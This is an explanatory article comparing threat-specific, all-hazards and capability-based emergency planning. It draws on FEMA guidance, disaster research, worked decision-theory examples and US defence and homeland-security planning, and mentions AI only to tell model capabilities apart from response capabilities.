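# Threat-specific, all-hazards and capability-based emergency planning

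## Three ways to plan for emergencies

Emergency planning means deciding, before a disaster, who will do what in response, and with which people, money and equipment. Governments do most of it, from town councils to national ministries, though hospitals, factories and software companies also write their own plans. All of them have to plan for events they can describe, but the actual event often doesn't match the description.

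Planners prepare for emergencies in three ways. In threat-specific planning, they write a separate plan for each named threat, with its own procedures, equipment and roles. In all-hazards planning, they write one basic plan around the functions that most emergencies need, such as warning people and moving them, and add short annexes for what is specific to each hazard. In capability-based planning, they use a wide set of planning scenarios, which are hypothetical events rather than forecasts, to list what responders must be able to do, and then fund the missing capabilities. Advocates of the three approaches disagree about which preparations still work when an event differs from the plan.

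*Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide for state and local planners, lists scenario-based, function-based and capabilities-based planning, which correspond roughly to threat-specific, all-hazards and capability-based planning. FEMA notes that planners commonly combine these methods, and that some regard the capability-based method as itself a combination of the other two because it moves from scenario to task to capability. Threat-specific and all-hazards planning are ways of writing a plan, while capability-based planning is mainly a way of deciding what to build under a limited budget. A city can therefore keep an all-hazards plan and use the capability-based method to choose its purchases.

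### One city, three hazards

A hypothetical city has a river, a chemical works and an airport, so its planners must prepare for a flood, a release of toxic gas and an outbreak of a new infection brought in by air travellers. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| | What planners write down | What they buy | What they rehearse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-specific | Three separate plans: which streets flood at which river level, how far the gas from each tank could spread, how clinics report and isolate cases | Pumps and sandbags; gas detectors and protective suits; masks, tests and vaccine refrigerators | A levee breach, a leak at the works, a day of mass vaccination |
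| All-hazards | One basic plan, annexes for warning, evacuation, shelter and communications, and a short annex for each of the three hazards | A public alert system, radios that work across agencies, camp beds, an operations centre with its own power | Opening the operations centre, sending a warning and running a shelter, with a different hazard each year |
| Capability-based | A list of targets drawn from these three scenarios and many others, such as "house 5,000 people within 12 hours, for two weeks", with the present shortfall beside each | Whatever closes the most important gaps, perhaps trained shelter staff | Whether the city can meet the target: 5,000 people, 12 hours |

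A fire crew can find the substance, the tank and the safe distance in a threat-specific chemical plan, which is more detail than the other approaches are likely to provide during an emergency. However, threat-specific plans duplicate each other. The flood plan and the chemical plan each include an evacuation procedure, possibly with different routes and different officials in charge, and nobody may notice the differences until both plans apply at once.

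All-hazards planners try to remove that duplication. In a very similar example from FEMA, floods, wildfires and chemical releases may all lead a city to order an evacuation and open shelters. The speed of onset and the area affected differ, but the general tasks stay the same. Planners still have to write down the exceptions. In the outbreak, evacuation does little and a crowded shelter helps to spread the virus. Even for the gas, residents may be safer indoors with the windows shut.

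Much of the disagreement is about two quantities. One is the value of generic capacity, meaning people, authority, communications or supplies that are useful in most emergencies. The other is transfer, meaning how much preparing for one threat improves the response to another. If transfer is high, the city can prepare for all three threats for little more than the cost of preparing for one. If it is low, the camp beds and radios will be of little help to the people dealing with the gas.

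### Inside an all-hazards plan

An all-hazards plan usually includes hazard-specific parts and has three layers.

The first is the basic plan, which FEMA now calls the base plan. It sets out who in the city is responsible for what in an emergency, on what legal authority, and who coordinates with whom. FEMA's checklist includes the conditions under which a senior official's emergency powers begin and end, the delegation of some of those powers in advance, and the order of succession if the official is absent.

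Functional annexes form the second layer, with one for each job that recurs across emergencies. A communications annex covers how crews with incompatible radios will talk to each other, and how the city will reach residents when the telephone and internet networks fail (FEMA suggests loudspeakers, sirens and knocking on doors). FEMA asks planners to name a lead and at least two alternates for every key position in the emergency operations centre, the room from which officials coordinate a response. A logistics annex covers staging areas, distribution points and ways of moving goods through quarantine lines and police checkpoints. Hardly any of this depends on what caused the emergency.

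The third layer consists of hazard annexes, which FEMA says should contain only what differs from the functional annexes. In FEMA's example, the mutual-aid annex covers how to request crews and equipment from neighbouring towns, so the pandemic annex needs to add only that those towns may have none to spare because they face the same disease. FEMA also wants the pandemic annex to allow for disrupted supply chains, restrictions on movement, vaccination and a much longer operation. A terrorism annex needs less, because FEMA regards terrorism as a motive rather than a mode of attack. Fire and ambulance crews respond to a deliberate chemical release much as they would to a spill, so the annex need only cover the differences.

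The procedures of individual departments sit below all three layers. For example, a plan assigns fires to the fire department, and the department's own manual covers which hoses to use.

Deciding which hazards need a separate plan takes judgement. *Hazard-specific plans*, a page from an emergency management course at Australia's Charles Sturt University, offers three tests. A hazard may need its own plan if it makes unusually complex or specific demands on organisations, if it involves many organisations that do not normally take part in emergency management, or if experts understand it well enough to plan for it in detail. The city's chemical works probably meets the last test, because engineers know what the tanks hold. The outbreak meets the second, because it involves laboratories, schools and pharmacies. The flood may meet none, and a short annex could be enough. According to the university,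 hazard-specific plans supplement the all-hazards plan and must connect to it.

Planners are not always free to choose among these approaches. Some American states require local committees to write chemical emergency plans, and federal programmes impose special requirements on communities near nuclear power plants. FEMA accepts stand-alone plans in such cases if the main plan refers to them and summarises how the plans fit together.

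Too much detail can also make a plan less useful. In *Are You Prepared for All Hazards?*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, emergency manager Lucien Canton warns that staff may never read a plan as thick as a telephone book, let alone consult it in a crisis. FEMA lists overlong plans among common mistakes, but it warns equally against plans so general that they give too little direction. It gives no formula for how much detail to include.

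### Where the approaches came from

Modern emergency planning owes much to civil defence, which aimed to protect civilians against air raids and later nuclear attack. Civil defence was a clear example of threat-specific planning. Its sirens, shelters and wardens were meant for enemy attack, and in the United States separate offices dealt with natural disasters, flood insurance and fire.

The American turn toward all-hazards planning came in 1979, when President Carter merged many of these offices into FEMA by executive order. According to a timeline from the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, the new agency took over from agencies including the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, the Federal Disaster Assistance Administration and the US Fire Administration. Officials now had to prepare for both bombings and floods, so they had an obvious reason to look for what the two had in common.

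The all-hazards plan had a settled form by the 1990s. FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) describes a basic plan, functional annexes and hazard-specific appendices, and recommends covering a hazard's unique aspects inside the all-hazards plan instead of in stand-alone plans. The 2021 guide keeps the same structure. Twenty-five years of use suggest that planners find it workable, but a record of performance in disasters would be stronger evidence.

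Other countries also moved towards all-hazards planning, as did nuclear regulators and planners, although nuclear emergencies seem as specialised as any. In 2015 the council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, urged its members to take an all-hazards approach to national risks. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Towards an All-Hazards Approach to Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2018) collected lessons for nuclear planners from chemical accidents and other non-nuclear events. William Magwood, the agency's director-general, presented it as a step in a long process, prompted in part by the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Since 2025, however, the United States government has proposed replacing all-hazards planning with a "risk-informed" approach, which directs money to the risks assessed as largest.

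Capability-based planning has military origins. Through the 1990s, the US armed forces sized themselves around two major regional wars. A defence official quoted in DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* called this method "scenario-based, threat-based planning" and thought it had been useful when adopted but had become less so. The Pentagon sent Congress its periodic review of strategy on 30 September 2001, as Garamone (2001) reported in *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear*. The foreword to that review, the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, lists the move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model as a central objective.

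The Department of Defense reasoned that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades ahead, but that planners could anticipate the means an adversary might use. It therefore proposed to focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy would be or where a war might occur. The doctrine did not arise mainly from the attacks of 11 September. Nextgov's *DOD strategy embraces uncertainty* (2001) reported that officials had largely written the review before the attacks, and some defence analysts dated the move away from threat-based planning to the early 1990s.

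Planners using the method still had to forecast. William Schneider, then chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued for generic and adaptable capabilities while the review was under way. But he also held in *U.S. Defense Strategy* that flexible forces need "not merely good but excellent intelligence", because commanders must see a change coming early enough to adapt.

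### Two meanings of "capability"

The Pentagon's review used "capability" to mean both what an adversary might be able to do and what American forces would need to be able to do in response. The same ambiguity is more troublesome in emergency planning that involves artificial intelligence.

Emergency planners use "capability" to mean a response capability, which is something a government or organisation can do in an emergency to a stated standard, such as housing 5,000 people within 12 hours. AI developers usually mean a model capability, which is something an AI model can do, including dangerous things such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software. The bank's ability to disconnect the affected systems within ten minutes is a response capability.

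The confusion matters because a rule of the form "if a model can do this, take these precautions" may well be threat-specific in an emergency planner's terms, even though it sounds capability-based. It ties prepared measures to one named danger.

### Three kinds of surprise

For a planner, a surprise is an event that differs from the one planned for. It can be a different size, a different kind, or something nobody had considered.

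In the first case, the city's river floods, as expected, but the water covers twice the area shown on the map. The actions in the plan are still the right ones, but the city runs short of boats, beds and rested staff. A detailed flood plan should keep much of its value here if the city can find more of each and the planners did not put the shelters on ground that is now under water.

A plan works less well for a variant of the emergency it was written for. If the gas escapes from a railway wagon in the centre of town instead of a tank at the works, much of the plan still holds, including the details of the substance, the symptoms and the protective suits, but the evacuation routes now lead people towards the gas. For variants, FEMA recommends what it calls branching, which means writing options into the plan for a few major alternatives. For example, a state might prepare for a hurricane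 that travels up the coast, one that moves inland along a bay, and one that takes a middle track. FEMA tells planners to write branches only for important options, because they can't cover every variation.

An emergency can also come from a hazard that planners never considered. Suppose a satellite with a radioactive power source breaks up over the suburbs of a city that has no annex for radiation. Officials would have only the city's basic plan, its functional annexes and whatever they could improvise. The case for generic capacity looks strongest, in theory, in situations like this. FEMA points out that planners can add a new hazard annex quickly once someone has identified the threat, but after an emergency has begun, that helps only if it develops slowly.

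These kinds of surprise can overlap. A flood larger than planned for may burst a tank at the chemical works, turning a surprise of size into a surprise of kind. Specialists call this a Natech accident, in which a natural hazard sets off a technological one, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's collection has a chapter on such accidents. Surprise also depends on who holds the plan, since an event missing from the city's list may have been on the health ministry's for years.

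Evidence on how officials handle unexpectedly large emergencies should not be pooled with evidence on how they handle unfamiliar ones. Officials who coped with a flood twice the planned size have shown that they can stretch their supplies and agreements, but this is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to an illness that no laboratory can yet identify.

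## The theoretical case for general and for specific preparation

Much of the argument for generic capacity comes from sociologists who studied how communities behaved in disasters. The Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University, began work in 1963 and within a decade had studied more than 100 disasters across the United States. Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) drew on that work in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, written for the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, later part of FEMA. They argued that many of the problems communities face in a disaster come from their own efforts to respond to it.

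### Demands from the hazard and demands from the response

Dynes and colleagues divided the demands of a disaster into two kinds. Agent-generated demands come from the hazard, which sociologists call the disaster agent. The researchers listed eight: warning people, preparing before impact, search and rescue, caring for the injured and dead, providing survivors with food and shelter, restoring services such as water and power, protecting against further dangers such as fire, and keeping order. Response-generated demands come from trying to do all of this at once, and they include communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordination, and settling who has authority.

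If the hypothetical city floods, getting families off their roofs is an agent-generated demand. Once the fire service, a neighbouring county, two charities and forty people with their own boats have arrived to help, keeping track of which streets they have searched is a response-generated demand, and it would be much the same if they had come for a gas leak. The number of organisations involved can be large. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, cites a Canadian team that counted 346 at a fire near Nanticoke in 1990.

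E. L. Quarantelli concluded that planning should be generic first, with special provisions for particular hazards, and that one organisation should coordinate all of it. Some of his evidence also concerns agent-generated demands. He argues that people go through the same process when deciding whether to believe a warning and leave, whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout. Across many kinds of disaster, survivors did most of the initial search and rescue, the less seriously injured tended to get treatment first, and responders made poor use of the available hospitals.

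He accepted that disasters differ, but thought that planners were sorting them by the wrong features. An earthquake and an explosion have different causes but give equally little warning. Two chemical accidents may have little in common if one substance explodes and the other asphyxiates. He preferred to compare disasters by features such as speed of onset, warning time, duration and area affected. By these measures, a sudden levee breach may be more similar to a gas leak than to a slow river flood, although a city would probably classify the breach and the river flood together.

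If coordination among strangers is the recurring problem, a written plan doesn't solve much of it. Quarantelli put more weight on meetings, drills, mutual-aid agreements and informal contacts between organisations. He also opposed planning for a strong central command, since each organisation in a disaster has its own lines of authority and has to act at the same time as the others. In 1972, however, he and his co-authors had argued that coordination is impossible without some system of overall control. The theory therefore supports building contacts in advance, but it is less clear about how much power to give one official.

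In 2003, when American officials were writing terrorism plans after the attacks of 11 September, Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell turned research of this kind into ten guidelines for emergency planners. They wanted communities to combine their separate hazard plans into one multi-hazard approach, and warned that the focus on the written document was taking effort away from the rest of the planning process. Government Technology's *Emergency Planning*, an extract from a 2007 handbook for local governments, contains eight similar principles. Like FEMA, it keeps hazard-specific material to a minimum, arguing that using the same staff, procedures and equipment for different hazards simplifies training and makes performance more reliable. Responders should train for the actions they are most likely to need, but also learn to improvise when their assessment of the event calls for something different.

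The evidence behind these principles comes from a limited range of events. Dynes and colleagues confined their report to natural disasters and excluded riots as a different sort of emergency, though they expected some of their findings to carry over. They also told planners to prepare for what was likely. They thought that imagining 10,000 casualties would only paralyse a planner, and that a single major disaster in the United States was very unlikely to kill more than 100 people. That is sensible advice for most towns, but it means that the case for generic planning rests largely on disasters of ordinary size. Quarantelli himself regarded catastrophes as different in kind from disasters, and made the point again after Hurricane Katrina in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*.

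The fact that two disasters make similar demands also does not guarantee that preparing for one will help much with the other. Dynes and colleagues saw this in at least one case, complaining that planners with military backgrounds wrongly expected military methods to work in civilian disasters. Researchers have to measure how much preparation transfers, and a later section covers their attempts.

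### What a city cannot improvise

The simplest argument for specific plans is that some preparations take longer than the emergency takes to unfold. Officials can open a telephone line on the day of an emergency, but they can't build a levee or manufacture an antidote that quickly. Someone has to order these in advance, and is unlikely to do so without the threat in mind.

Paul Davis, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, recalls in *Rethinking Defense Planning* (2007) that around 2000 many US planners expected rapid campaigns in which air power would dominate. They strongly opposed buying a new generation of heavy armoured vehicles. A few years later American troops were fighting an insurgency in Iraq, and the Pentagon urgently ordered vehicles that could withstand mines and ambushes. Davis uses the episode to argue for flexible forces, because the planners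 had expected the wrong kind of war. But it also supports the case for specific preparation, because the United States still needed the vehicles even though it had adaptable soldiers and a very large budget.

After a tornado struck the Flint-Beecher area of Michigan in 1953, local people took between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 927 casualties to hospital within three to four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations. Dynes and colleagues cite this as evidence that disaster victims are not helpless. They found that victims can cope with most immediate problems, except those that need special equipment or highly specialised skills. A planner with little money might go further and conclude that, if neighbours will do much of the general work unasked, public funds do more good when spent on work neighbours can't do, such as treating burns or decontaminating patients. This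 reasoning does not apply to coordination, which gets harder as more volunteers turn up.

A specific plan also gives crews something definite to practise. They can repeat a sequence of detector, suit, safe distance and decontamination until they no longer need the manual, whereas nobody can rehearse "an emergency" in that detail. Practice matters most where the usual habit is wrong and general readiness therefore does harm. Fire crews normally try to arrive and start work quickly. Quarantelli notes that with an unidentified chemical they should hold back until they know more, and that some departments can turn a minor chemical accident into a major one by following their daily routine.

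The remaining argument for threat-specific planning is political and concerns what planners can get funded. Legislators will often pay for protection against a threat they can picture, which may not be a likely one, but they tend to see spare capacity as waste. Davis says that budget cutters in the Pentagon and Congress punish managers who admit to holding reserve funds. During the Cold War, American planning for conventional war kept returning to a Soviet attack through the Fulda Gap, a sector of Germany that US forces defended, and it took a series of defence secretaries to broaden it. If a city can get money for a chemical plan and none for generic capacity, the chemical plan may be the better choice even if its benefits are narrower. Quarantelli, however, thought generic programmes had the political advantage because they can unite many interest groups behind one budget.

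### A worked comparison

The choice between specific and generic preparation depends on how likely the specific threat is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a city can afford only one of two programmes. A specific plan removes 80% of the loss from the threat it is designed for and 10% of the loss from any other. Generic capacity removes 40% of the loss from any threat. Assume all the threats would do equal damage, and let *p* be the probability that the next emergency is the one the specific plan is designed for.

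On average, the specific plan removes 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the loss, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.7*p*. Generic capacity removes 0.4 of the loss whatever happens. The specific plan therefore reduces expected loss more only if *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

Few cities face a single threat that makes up so much of the probability. But if the threats differ in how much damage they do, *p* becomes the named threat's share of the expected loss. A threat that causes only one emergency in ten then passes the 43% threshold if it does about seven times as much damage as each of the others.

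The result also depends on transfer, which is 10% in this example. The break-even share rises to 50% with no transfer and falls to 20% with transfer of 30%. Higher transfer here strengthens the case for the specific plan rather than for generic capacity, because a flood plan that also works fairly well for a gas leak is less risky.

A planner who distrusts the probabilities can compare worst cases instead. The specific plan does worst against a threat it wasn't written for, when 90% of the loss remains. With generic capacity, at most 60% remains, so its worst case is better.

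Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, also requires no probabilities. For each threat, the planner calculates each option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option for that threat. The planner then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Generic capacity has a regret of 0.4 if the named threat strikes, because it removes that much less of the loss than the specific plan would. The specific plan has a regret of 0.3 if another threat strikes. Its largest regret is smaller, so the planner chooses it.

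Now suppose the city could write a specific plan for any of its threats but can still afford only one programme. If it chooses the flood plan and there is a gas leak, its regret is 0.7, because the flood plan removes 10% of the loss and the gas plan would have removed 80%. Generic capacity's largest regret is still 0.4, which is now the smallest of any option.

| | Loss removed, named threat | Loss removed, other threats | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, a plan for every threat available |
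|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific plan | 80% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Generic capacity | 40% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The planner has switched from the flood plan to generic capacity because of a gas plan that the city doesn't adopt. Many decision theorists regard this sensitivity to unchosen options as a defect in minimax regret. For emergency planners, it is at least a useful warning that a specific plan can look good by this rule when officials compare it only with generic capacity, but much worse once they consider the other plans they could have written.

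### Threats that defeat a general response

The example so far assumes that generic capacity always does some good. But against some threats, a response may fail entirely if it lacks one specific element. Buses, radios and rested staff won't save a patient who needs an antidote that nobody has stocked. This can be called the all-or-nothing condition.

Military planners face a similar problem. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis considers what it would take to stop an invading army quickly. The defenders must deploy forces and supplies, establish command and surveillance, suppress or evade air defences, and attack the advancing troops. He wants planners to identify and address every potentially critical component, since excellent aircraft are of little use if nobody can find the enemy.

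If the named threat meets the all-or-nothing condition and the other threats don't, generic capacity alone removes nothing from the named threat, and the average for generic capacity falls to 0.4(1 − *p*). The break-even share for the specific plan drops from 43% to 3/11, or about 27%. Generic capacity also loses its advantage in the worst case, since it may now remove nothing, while the specific plan always removes at least 10%. Even when a plan for every threat is available, the specific plan now has a slightly smaller maximum regret (0.7 against 0.8).

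But the city may be able to buy the missing element without the rest of the specific plan. Suppose this uses enough of the budget to lower the general reduction from 40% to 35%, while letting the general response work against the named threat too.

| | Loss removed, named threat | Loss removed, other threats | Largest regret, a plan for every threat available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific plan for the named threat | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |
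| Generic capacity alone | 0% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Generic capacity plus the missing element | 35% | 35% | 0.45 |

The combination has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected loss when the named threat's share is between 12.5% and about 36%. Above that range, the specific plan has the lowest expected loss. Below it, generic capacity alone does, although a cautious planner might still add the threat-specific element.

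This solution works less well if many threats meet the condition. If each element lowers the general reduction by another five percentage points, adding five of them leaves a reduction of only 15%, which is little better than what a specific plan achieves against threats it doesn't name. A city also can't stock the missing element for a threat that nobody has thought of. The most valuable generic capacity might then be working out what is missing and producing it quickly, which requires laboratories and manufacturers more than camp beds. The early disaster studies are probably a poor guide to how common such threats are, because the response to a flood or tornado seldom fails for lack of a single item.

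### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Planners often can't agree on a probability such as *p*. Davis describes deep uncertainty as a game in which neither the rules nor the odds are known. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such situations, now called robust decision making. Analysts using it start with possible policies and look for the futures in which each would fail, whereas they usually settle on a forecast and then look for the best policy.

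The analysts first agree with decision-makers on the policies to compare, the measures of success, the uncertain quantities, and a model that connects them. They then run the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first agreeing how likely each combination is. They look for what the failures of a promising policy have in common, revise the policy to address that weakness, and run the model again. The aim is to find a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures and to describe the conditions in which it would still fail. Analysts often measure performance by regret, in which case their results also depend on which policies they compare. Researchers have since piloted the method on AI emergencies, as a later section describes.

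Without the all-or-nothing condition, the city's original problem has sixteen possible futures if the named threat's share is 10%, 25%, 40% or 55% and transfer is 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Generic capacity removes more of the loss in nine of them, and the specific plan removes more in the other seven. The specific plan always does better when the share is 55%, but at lower shares it does better only when transfer is high enough.

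Critics object that the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. If the analyst tests shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% instead, generic capacity wins in fifteen of the sixteen futures, although nothing about the city has changed. Officials who are told that a policy succeeded in 94% of futures may treat those futures as equally likely, in which case the choice of scenarios largely determines the choice of policy.

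A defender of the method can reply that analysts should look for the boundary between success and failure instead of counting futures. Here that boundary is the break-even share, which is 50% with no transfer, 43% with transfer of 10%, 33% with 20%, and 20% with 30%. Testing more futures on one side of the boundary doesn't move it. If transfer is 10%, officials who can't agree whether a threat's share is 5% or 15% may still agree that it is below 43%, which is enough to decide.

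This seems a good answer to the objection about counting, but it doesn't help with possibilities the analysts left out, which in effect get a weight of zero. If the model omits the all-or-nothing condition, generic capacity will remove 40% of the loss in every run, however many there are.

Planners may leave out a scenario because it is unwelcome, not only because they failed to imagine it. Davis warns that defence planners may never get around to the more uncomfortable scenarios, or may avoid those that policymakers disregard. He writes that before the invasion of Iraq there was too little planning for the period after the fighting, because key policymakers insisted it would not be an issue and the military had no interest in it. One of his suggestions to Congress was to protect analysts who argue for contrary views. Such an analyst might have got that scenario onto the list, which more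 computer runs would not have done.

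## How capability-based planning is done

The Pentagon adopted capability-based planning as a principle in 2001, but its officials had not agreed on a procedure. Davis, at RAND, proposed one in a 2002 monograph for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He included a limited budget in his definition of capability-based planning because planners without one could ask for everything. American civil emergency planners soon adapted the method, dropping some of its steps.

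### The two wars that came before

For nearly forty years, American defence planners had worked from what Davis calls a bounding threat, sizing the armed forces to win one or two very demanding scenarios. In *Defense Governance and Management*, a guide for foreign defence ministries, Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) identify the unwritten assumption behind this approach, which is that forces able to defeat a few well-understood threats will also cope with any lesser one.

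The assumption held up reasonably well during the Cold War. According to Davis, this was because the Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so the forces that opposed it were varied enough for many other uses. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin replaced the Soviet threat in planning with two regional wars, an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea, which planners assumed would overlap. Each scenario specified the enemy, the days of warning, the dates of mobilisation and the units on both sides. General Colin Powell had suggested more generic eastern and western wars in 1990, but Aspin found them too abstract.

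In their scenarios, planners gave Iraq and North Korea larger forces than either seemed likely to have, and apparently believed that this covered the worst case. Davis disagreed, because a scenario that is hard in one respect tends to be easy in another. Massing a huge army gives the defenders warning, and a familiar theatre may have well-stocked bases. A smaller attack without warning could be harder to stop. In studies he had worked on, an extra division often made less difference than the forces that could fight in the first days, a fact that the standard scenarios obscured.

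Neither war happened as planned. *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that it was the United States that invaded Iraq, and that North Korea has not invaded the South. Meanwhile, American forces fought both insurgents and dispersed irregular groups, which neither scenario involved.

### From a list of wars to a budget

Planners who follow Davis begin by listing plausible conflicts by name. His example list has fifteen, including the two standard invasions, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, a war between India and Pakistan, and American attacks on drug lords in Latin America. He considers such a list useful mainly for helping planners imagine more possibilities, since they can learn almost nothing from a name about how a war would go.

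They then vary the circumstances of each important conflict. Davis groups these into six categories: the political context, including allies and warning time; each side's aims and strategy; the size of the forces; how well they fight; terrain and weather; and technical assumptions, such as how fast an army can move. Each combination is a separate case, and together the cases form what he calls a scenario space. The old method examined only one or two points in that space. A city could do the same with its flood scenario by varying the hour, the season, the state of the roads and whether the power is still on. Planners for AI emergencies have since built a similar scenario matrix, which a later section describes.

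The third step is to state what the forces must achieve. Davis wants planners to express this as a mission, such as halting an invasion quickly, rather than as a quantity of aircraft or communications bandwidth. A mission leaves the means open. For example, pilots can get past air defences by destroying them, flying stealthy aircraft or firing from a distance, but a planner who demands a particular number of radar-hunting aircraft has ruled out the alternatives too early. Davis would also keep the list of missions short. A defence secretary need not tell the Air Force to seek control of the air, because it will do so anyway.

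Planners next test their options across the scenario space. Davis's main example is stopping an armoured invasion within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders have at most two and a half days. Davis and his colleagues varied five quantities: the army's speed, the number of vehicles the defenders must destroy before it stops, the delay before they can get past its air defences, the number of aircraft available on the first day, and the number of vehicles each aircraft destroys per day.

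The following simplified version of the calculation ignores reinforcements:

distance = speed × (delay + vehicles to destroy ÷ vehicles destroyed per day)

The table uses values from the range that Davis tested. It assumes that the defenders must destroy 1,000 vehicles and that each aircraft destroys eight a day.

| Army's speed (km per day) | Delay from air defences (days) | Aircraft | Distance covered (km) |
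|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 100 | 79 |
| 35 | 5 | 100 | 219 |
| 35 | 5 | 200 | 197 |
| 70 | 1 | 100 | 158 |

The second and third rows show that if the air defences hold out for five days, even doubling the number of aircraft barely helps, so the money would be better spent on shortening the delay. A planner who looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that 100 aircraft are enough. As in robust decision making, analysts report where in the scenario space an option succeeds and fails, instead of giving it a single score. His own method depends on fairly simple models, since detailed simulations contain too many assumptions to vary. He recommends checking the simple models against war games, detailed simulations and real evidence.

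The tests show what an option can do, but not how much of it to buy. Davis argues that planners can't settle this by multiplying the probability of each war by its consequences, because some wars are improbable only as long as the United States is ready for them. His argument doesn't apply to natural hazards, because being ready for an earthquake doesn't make it less likely. Civil planners who have good probability estimates therefore have less reason to set them aside.

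Finally, planners choose a portfolio, a set of purchases that fits the budget. Davis illustrates this with a scorecard of invented values. He scores each option out of ten for its usefulness in two classes of conflict, its effect on force management, and how far it reassures allies and deters enemies. He then weights and combines these scores, which gives the existing force an overall score of 5.0.

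| Option | Combined score | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Package of small precision bombs | 6.2 | 50 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 250 |
| Support units that let brigades operate independently | 7.1 | 300 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | 600 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 6.4 | 1,000 |
| Command and surveillance package 2 | 7.0 | 2,000 |

Davis divides each option's score by its cost to get the order shown. Dividing the improvement over the existing force by the cost would be more natural and gives the same order, although the standing headquarters and the self-sufficient brigades then almost tie. The first three options together cost $600 million, the same as the fighter squadron. Two of them, the headquarters and the brigades, are close to generic capacity.

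Davis admits that the weights are a matter of judgement. He suggests repeating the exercise with about three sets of weights, each representing a respectable view of what the armed forces need. Officials find it hard to refuse options that rank high under every set, even when they prefer others. In his experience, these options have included spare parts and large stocks of precision munitions, which may lack a champion in any one organisation. The ranking also depends on what the forces already own. If they had no F-22s, he notes, the first squadrons might be worth their high price.

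### Fifteen scenarios and thirty-seven capabilities

A presidential directive of December 2003 told the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set national goals for emergency preparedness, and DHS adopted capability-based planning to do so. *The National Preparedness System*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes a system of six documents, including a set of planning scenarios, a list of tasks and a list of capabilities. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) explains how officials got from the scenarios to the capabilities.

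They started with fifteen National Planning Scenarios:

- an improvised nuclear device, a radiological device and a conventional bomb
- attacks with anthrax, plague, blister agent and nerve agent
- a release of toxic industrial chemicals and a chlorine tank explosion
- contaminated food, a foreign animal disease and pandemic influenza
- a major earthquake, a major hurricane and a major cyber attack

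Terrorist attacks dominate the list because DHS reasoned that the country had less experience with them than with natural disasters and needed the extra practice. This is a sensible way to choose what to rehearse but a weaker basis for deciding what to buy, because purchases should also reflect how much harm each event is likely to cause.

Officials then worked out the tasks that the scenarios would require of governments, companies, charities and the public. They compiled nearly 4,800 tasks in the Universal Task List, without specifying who should perform them. Working groups grouped the most critical tasks into capabilities, with 36 in an earlier version and 37 in 2007. More than 120 national associations took part. Some capabilities, such as evacuation, public warning and mass care (shelter and food), would be useful in most disasters, while others, such as bomb disposal and counter-terrorism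 investigation, have much narrower uses. DHS left out routine firefighting, ordinary policing and seasonal flooding because it assumed that local authorities could already handle them.

Each entry lists what people must do and how quickly. The affected population should know about an order to stay indoors within 15 minutes of officials giving it. If there is advance warning of an event, an evacuation should finish within 72 hours of the order. When preventive medicine is needed, the first shift should reach the distribution site within three hours of notification, and everyone at risk should get an initial dose within 48 hours of the decision to provide it. The entries also list the plans, staff, equipment, training and exercises each capability needs, because supplies such as antibiotics help only if someone can distribute them.

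The working groups set quantities by estimating how much of each resource the scenarios would require. For medical supplies, the targets were two receiving and storage sites in every state and 20% more stock than usual at local treatment facilities. DHS told the groups not to let their knowledge of existing resources limit their thinking, so the targets describe an ideal. DHS stressed that the targets were neither mandates nor promises of federal money.

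The civil version follows the early steps of Davis's procedure more fully than the later ones. DHS moved from threats to missions, tasks and targets, but its process did not test competing options across thousands of variations or rank them by cost. It left investment decisions to later analysis of risk and regional priorities. By Davis's standards, using fifteen scenarios is a great improvement on using two, but planners would still have to vary the circumstances within each one.

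### Targets set by each community

National targets fit some places badly, because a coastal city and an inland farming county face different dangers. Since 2012, American communities have had a standard procedure for setting their own targets, the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). According to FEMA (2020), the first edition of its THIRA guide explained how to identify local threats and set a target for each of the "core capabilities" in the National Preparedness Goal. A second edition in 2013 added an estimate of the resources needed. The third combined THIRA with a review in which communities evaluate their preparedness.

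The City of Riviera Beach's *CEMP Review Final 2019* (2019), a review of a Florida city's emergency plan, summarises the procedure in three steps. The community identifies the threats and hazards of concern, describes how each would affect the community given its vulnerabilities, and uses those effects to set its capability targets. The review also recommends that the hazard annexes in the city's all-hazards plan match the county's THIRA, so that the annexes and the capability targets are based on the same list of threats.

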